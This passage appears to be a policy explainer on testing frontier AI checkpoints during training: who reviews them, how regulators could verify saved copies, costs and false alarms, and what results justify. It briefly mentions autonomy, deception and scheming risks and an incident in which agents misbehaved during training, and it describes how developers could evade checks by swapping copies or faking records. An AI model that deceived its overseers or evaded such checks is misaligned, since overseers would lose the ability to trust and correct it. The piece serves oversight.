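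A developer can also delay internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. A 10-day test would fit within that period.

Checkpoint reviews tend to give the least warning of the harms that can happen earliest. Autonomy and deception can cause trouble inside the company before release. The Frontier Model Forum points out that misuse by people with few resources usually requires wide access to a model, so developers can deal with it closer to release. But the evidence so far suggests that biology knowledge is visible in base models, while many of the skills behind autonomous cyberattacks may grow during post-training. A review of pretraining checkpoints would therefore give the longest notice of biological misuse, which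 mostly arises after release unless someone steals the model first.

### Who would do the reviewing?

The easiest design is to have companies test their own checkpoints and report the results. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to assess the risks of their models "before and during training", as appropriate, and to share sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) lists what companies could tell governments before a training run starts, including the expected dates, compute and capability level, whether the data include biological sequences, how the company will watch for surprises, and how many weeks its testers will have.

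A government could check these items against one another. If a company planned a huge run on a huge dataset but predicted only modest capabilities, officials could ask why. Belfield argues that the burden would be small because companies already have the information, although they may regard dates and compute figures as commercially sensitive. A regulator would learn from such a notice when to look and which skills to look for. It wouldn't learn whether the company's tests were any good, and a company with weak tests can honestly report low scores.

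A second design puts outside evaluators inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

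Evaluators with this kind of access could notice that a checkpoint should be tested before the company has decided to report anything. But an assessor that OpenAI has asked to study one question may never see a pretraining checkpoint. A delay in publication could also use up the whole lead time, unless the evaluator is free to warn the government privately. Both arrangements are voluntary, so either company could end or narrow them.

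In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organizations asked for mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before companies use them internally. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. A requirement to hire an auditor specifies little about what the auditor may test, so its value for checkpoint reviews will depend on the access companies grant.

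Apollo Research suggests expanding an evaluator's access in steps. At first, the evaluator would send the company a fixed set of tests to run on its own checkpoints. Later, the evaluator would test the checkpoints directly and could follow up on anything odd. Finally, the evaluator would review training data and the company's decisions. The first two steps would work just as well for dangerous capabilities as for scheming.

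The difference between those two steps matters for base models. A fixed test can fail because of a badly chosen prompt format, as the experiments with software bugs showed, and an evaluator who sees only the score can't fix the prompt and try again. Regulators should therefore want direct testing for any skill where elicitation makes a large difference, even if they accept company-run tests for factual knowledge.

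Under the third design, the company keeps checkpoints at regular intervals so that a regulator can have them tested later. Storing them is fairly easy. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so 21 weekly copies from a 150-day run would need 42 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The evaluators could work on the company's own computers, so the company wouldn't have to send copies anywhere else.

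Stored copies are more useful for investigating a problem than for warning of it. If a test on day 150 reveals a dangerous skill, evaluators can find the week it appeared with about five more tests, by testing the middle copy, then the middle copy of whichever half contains the change, and so on. At 10 days each, the tests would take 50 days unless evaluators ran several at once. The method also assumes that a skill stays once it has appeared, which isn't always true. Still, the company could use the result to decide when to test its next model, and evaluators could retest the old copies as better elicitation methods become available.

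Measure 1.2, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require companies to keep checkpoints for this purpose. California and New York do require companies to keep the unredacted versions of their published safety documents for five years. A rule for checkpoints could set a much shorter period, because a checkpoint loses most of its value as evidence once the company has trained several newer models.

### Could a regulator trust the saved copies?

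A company with something to hide could give inspectors copies from a weaker model. A regulator could partly guard against this by requiring the company to file a fingerprint, or hash, of each checkpoint when saving it. The hash is a short code computed from the whole file, and changing even one parameter changes the code. The regulator would learn nothing about the model from the hash, but could later use it to confirm that the company hadn't altered the copy. The hash can't show that the copy came from the real training run.

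*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes a three-part scheme for checking this. First, software built into the chips occasionally records a fingerprint of the parameters in their memory. Second, the company keeps a full record of each large training run, including the data, settings and a series of checkpoints. Third, governments track who owns the chips, so that nobody can secretly assemble a large supply.

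Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, and the company has to match every fingerprint they find to a run in its records. To test whether a record is genuine, inspectors start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the next stretch of training with the recorded data and settings, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. They need to repeat only a few randomly chosen stretches, so checking a run takes far less computing power than the run itself.

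Suppose a secret run used 1% of a company's chips and left a detectable trace on each. Inspectors who examined 300 random chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used. Faked training records are harder to catch when there are few of them. If a company faked 100 out of 1,000 stretches of training, rerunning 20 chosen at random would catch it about 88% of the time, but only 2% of the time if it faked just one.

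That is a serious weakness for dangerous capabilities, because a short stretch of fine-tuning may be enough to bring one out. A company could also do the fine-tuning on a few chips, which the scheme isn't designed to detect. Repeating a stretch of training never reproduces the saved copy exactly, because large computations on many chips contain small random differences. Inspectors have to allow for these differences, and a clever company might hide a change among them. Reinforcement learning would probably be even harder to repeat, because an agent's results can depend on outside tools and on the timing of many programs.

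The scheme would also take years to introduce, since it needs suitable chips, trusted computers for the inspectors and cooperation between countries. Even if it worked perfectly, it would only show how the company trained the model, so inspectors would still have to test each checkpoint to find out what it can do. For domestic regulation, evaluators who can see the training run as it happens are probably a cheaper safeguard against swapped copies. Shavit's scheme makes more sense where governments don't trust each other enough to allow that.

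### What are the arguments for and against?

The first argument for checkpoint reviews is that they give a company time to secure a dangerous model. Astra showed that a few weeks' notice can change how a company handles a release. The best reply is that security has to come earlier, because a thief can take a checkpoint the day a skill appears, before any test has found it. Reaching the highest levels of protection can also take far longer than a few weeks. Belfield notes that those levels would require companies to restrict hardware, software and staff quite differently from how they do now.

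That reply is right about basic security, which a company should have in place before training begins. But the most demanding measures slow down everyone's work, so companies are unlikely to adopt them for every model. The EU Code lets companies raise their protections in stages as capabilities grow, and they can use checkpoint tests to decide when to move to the next stage.

Checkpoint reviews would also give regulators a record of how skills develop. Regulators could compare a company's early scores with those of its finished models to learn how large a safety margin the next checkpoint needs. Critics can reasonably answer that developers change their methods with each generation, so the old margins may not hold. A record covering several models would at least show how much the gains between checkpoint and finished model vary. Without that record, regulators have to rely on the company's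 own estimate of those gains.

Reviews also cover the period when only the company's staff use a model. A simpler rule could provide much of the same coverage by requiring a test before any internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would. This would take fewer tests, and the copy tested would be close to the one people use. But a model can also act during training. In the OpenAI incident, the first signs of trouble appeared while agents were still in training. A rule on internal use would therefore have to cover training and testing environments where agents can run commands.

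False alarms are the most obvious drawback, and their cost depends mostly on what the rules require a company to do next. If a regulator ordered a 10-day pause after every worrying result, a company training on 100,000 processors worth $2 an hour each would lose $48 million per pause in idle hardware alone. The rules could instead let the company restrict access and start a better test while training continues, or use the processors for other work.

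The burden of testing is easier to control than the burden of pausing. The Frontier Model Forum describes companies that use a compute threshold and quick benchmarks to pick out the runs that need closer study. Apollo Research adds that evaluators can test checkpoints while the main run continues, so the reviews shouldn't delay a release. The reviews would still take up experts' time, though, and the same few experts may be needed to test finished models. Taking them away from that work could make safety worse. Running light tests throughout training and only a few thorough ones would limit this problem.

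Reviews can raise the risk of theft because they encourage companies to keep more copies of a model and give more people access to them. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on company hardware with tight limits on how much data can leave it. Apollo Research points out that these limits protect bulky secrets such as training data, but not a training trick that someone could describe in two sentences, which is usually protected by a confidentiality agreement. The limits should work fairly well for a model's parameters, which are also bulky.

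Companies can also game the triggers. If a rule depends on compute, they can stop just short of the threshold or shift to methods that use less compute. If they choose the dates, they can test the day before a mid-training stage that will greatly improve the model. Using several kinds of trigger makes gaming harder. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes among its triggers the point during training when a model passes the previous best on general benchmarks. A regulator could add the start and end of each training stage and test some stored checkpoints at random. The company would then have to make every checkpoint look weak, which is much harder than choosing a convenient date.

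Regulators may also be more reassured by a clean result than they should be. The most effective remedy is to have legal rules that state which decisions a clean checkpoint result may support, and that exclude the decision to release the model.

On balance, the arguments favor a modest form of review, with light tests throughout training, thorough tests at the end of each stage and before any internal use, and a duty to report alarming results within days. This would provide most of the benefit. Frequent thorough tests of early pretraining checkpoints would add much less, except when testing for knowledge, such as biology, that someone who stole the model could use immediately. Loss-based limits would be a separate tool because they restrict training without testing for any particular danger.

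### What could a result justify?

A positive result is strongest when the checkpoint itself performs the dangerous task. The Frontier Model Forum lists responses that fit this situation, including stronger security for the rest of the run, tighter access controls and additional safeguards before internal use. Companies that have signed the EU Code could also have to make the risks acceptable before continuing development.

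A regulator needs better evidence for steps that are costly or hard to reverse. An alarm from a light test may be wrong almost as often as it is right, so it can justify ordering a thorough test but not stopping a run for months. The regulator also needs to be able to act in time. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. A company on the hypothetical 150-day schedule could finish three models in a row during those 18 months.

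| Result from a checkpoint | Decisions it could support | Decisions it couldn't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| An unexpected jump on a light test | A thorough test, and limits on who can use the checkpoint | A long pause in training |
| A dangerous skill in the checkpoint itself | Stronger security, a halt to internal use until safeguards are ready, and a report to the regulator | A permanent ban on the finished model |
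| A dangerous skill after brief further training of a copy | Stronger security, since a thief could do the same training, and safeguards before the next stage | A claim that the original checkpoint already had the skill |
| A clean result from a thorough test | Continued training on a secure system until the next review | Release, publication of the parameters, or skipping later tests |

If a checkpoint review finds no dangerous capabilities, evaluators can also spend their time on a riskier model. The review can't replace the tests before internal use and before release, because those tests cover a model that didn't exist at the time of the review.

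*Declare and Justify* proposes a stricter rule. Developers would have to justify the assumptions behind their tests, such as adequate elicitation, and regulators would halt development if the developers couldn't, even if no test had found a danger. The paper argues that many of these assumptions can't currently be justified well, so the rule might stop most frontier training today. A regulator could apply the idea more gradually. The weaker a company's justification for a clean result, the sooner it would have to test again and the fewer people could use the model until then.
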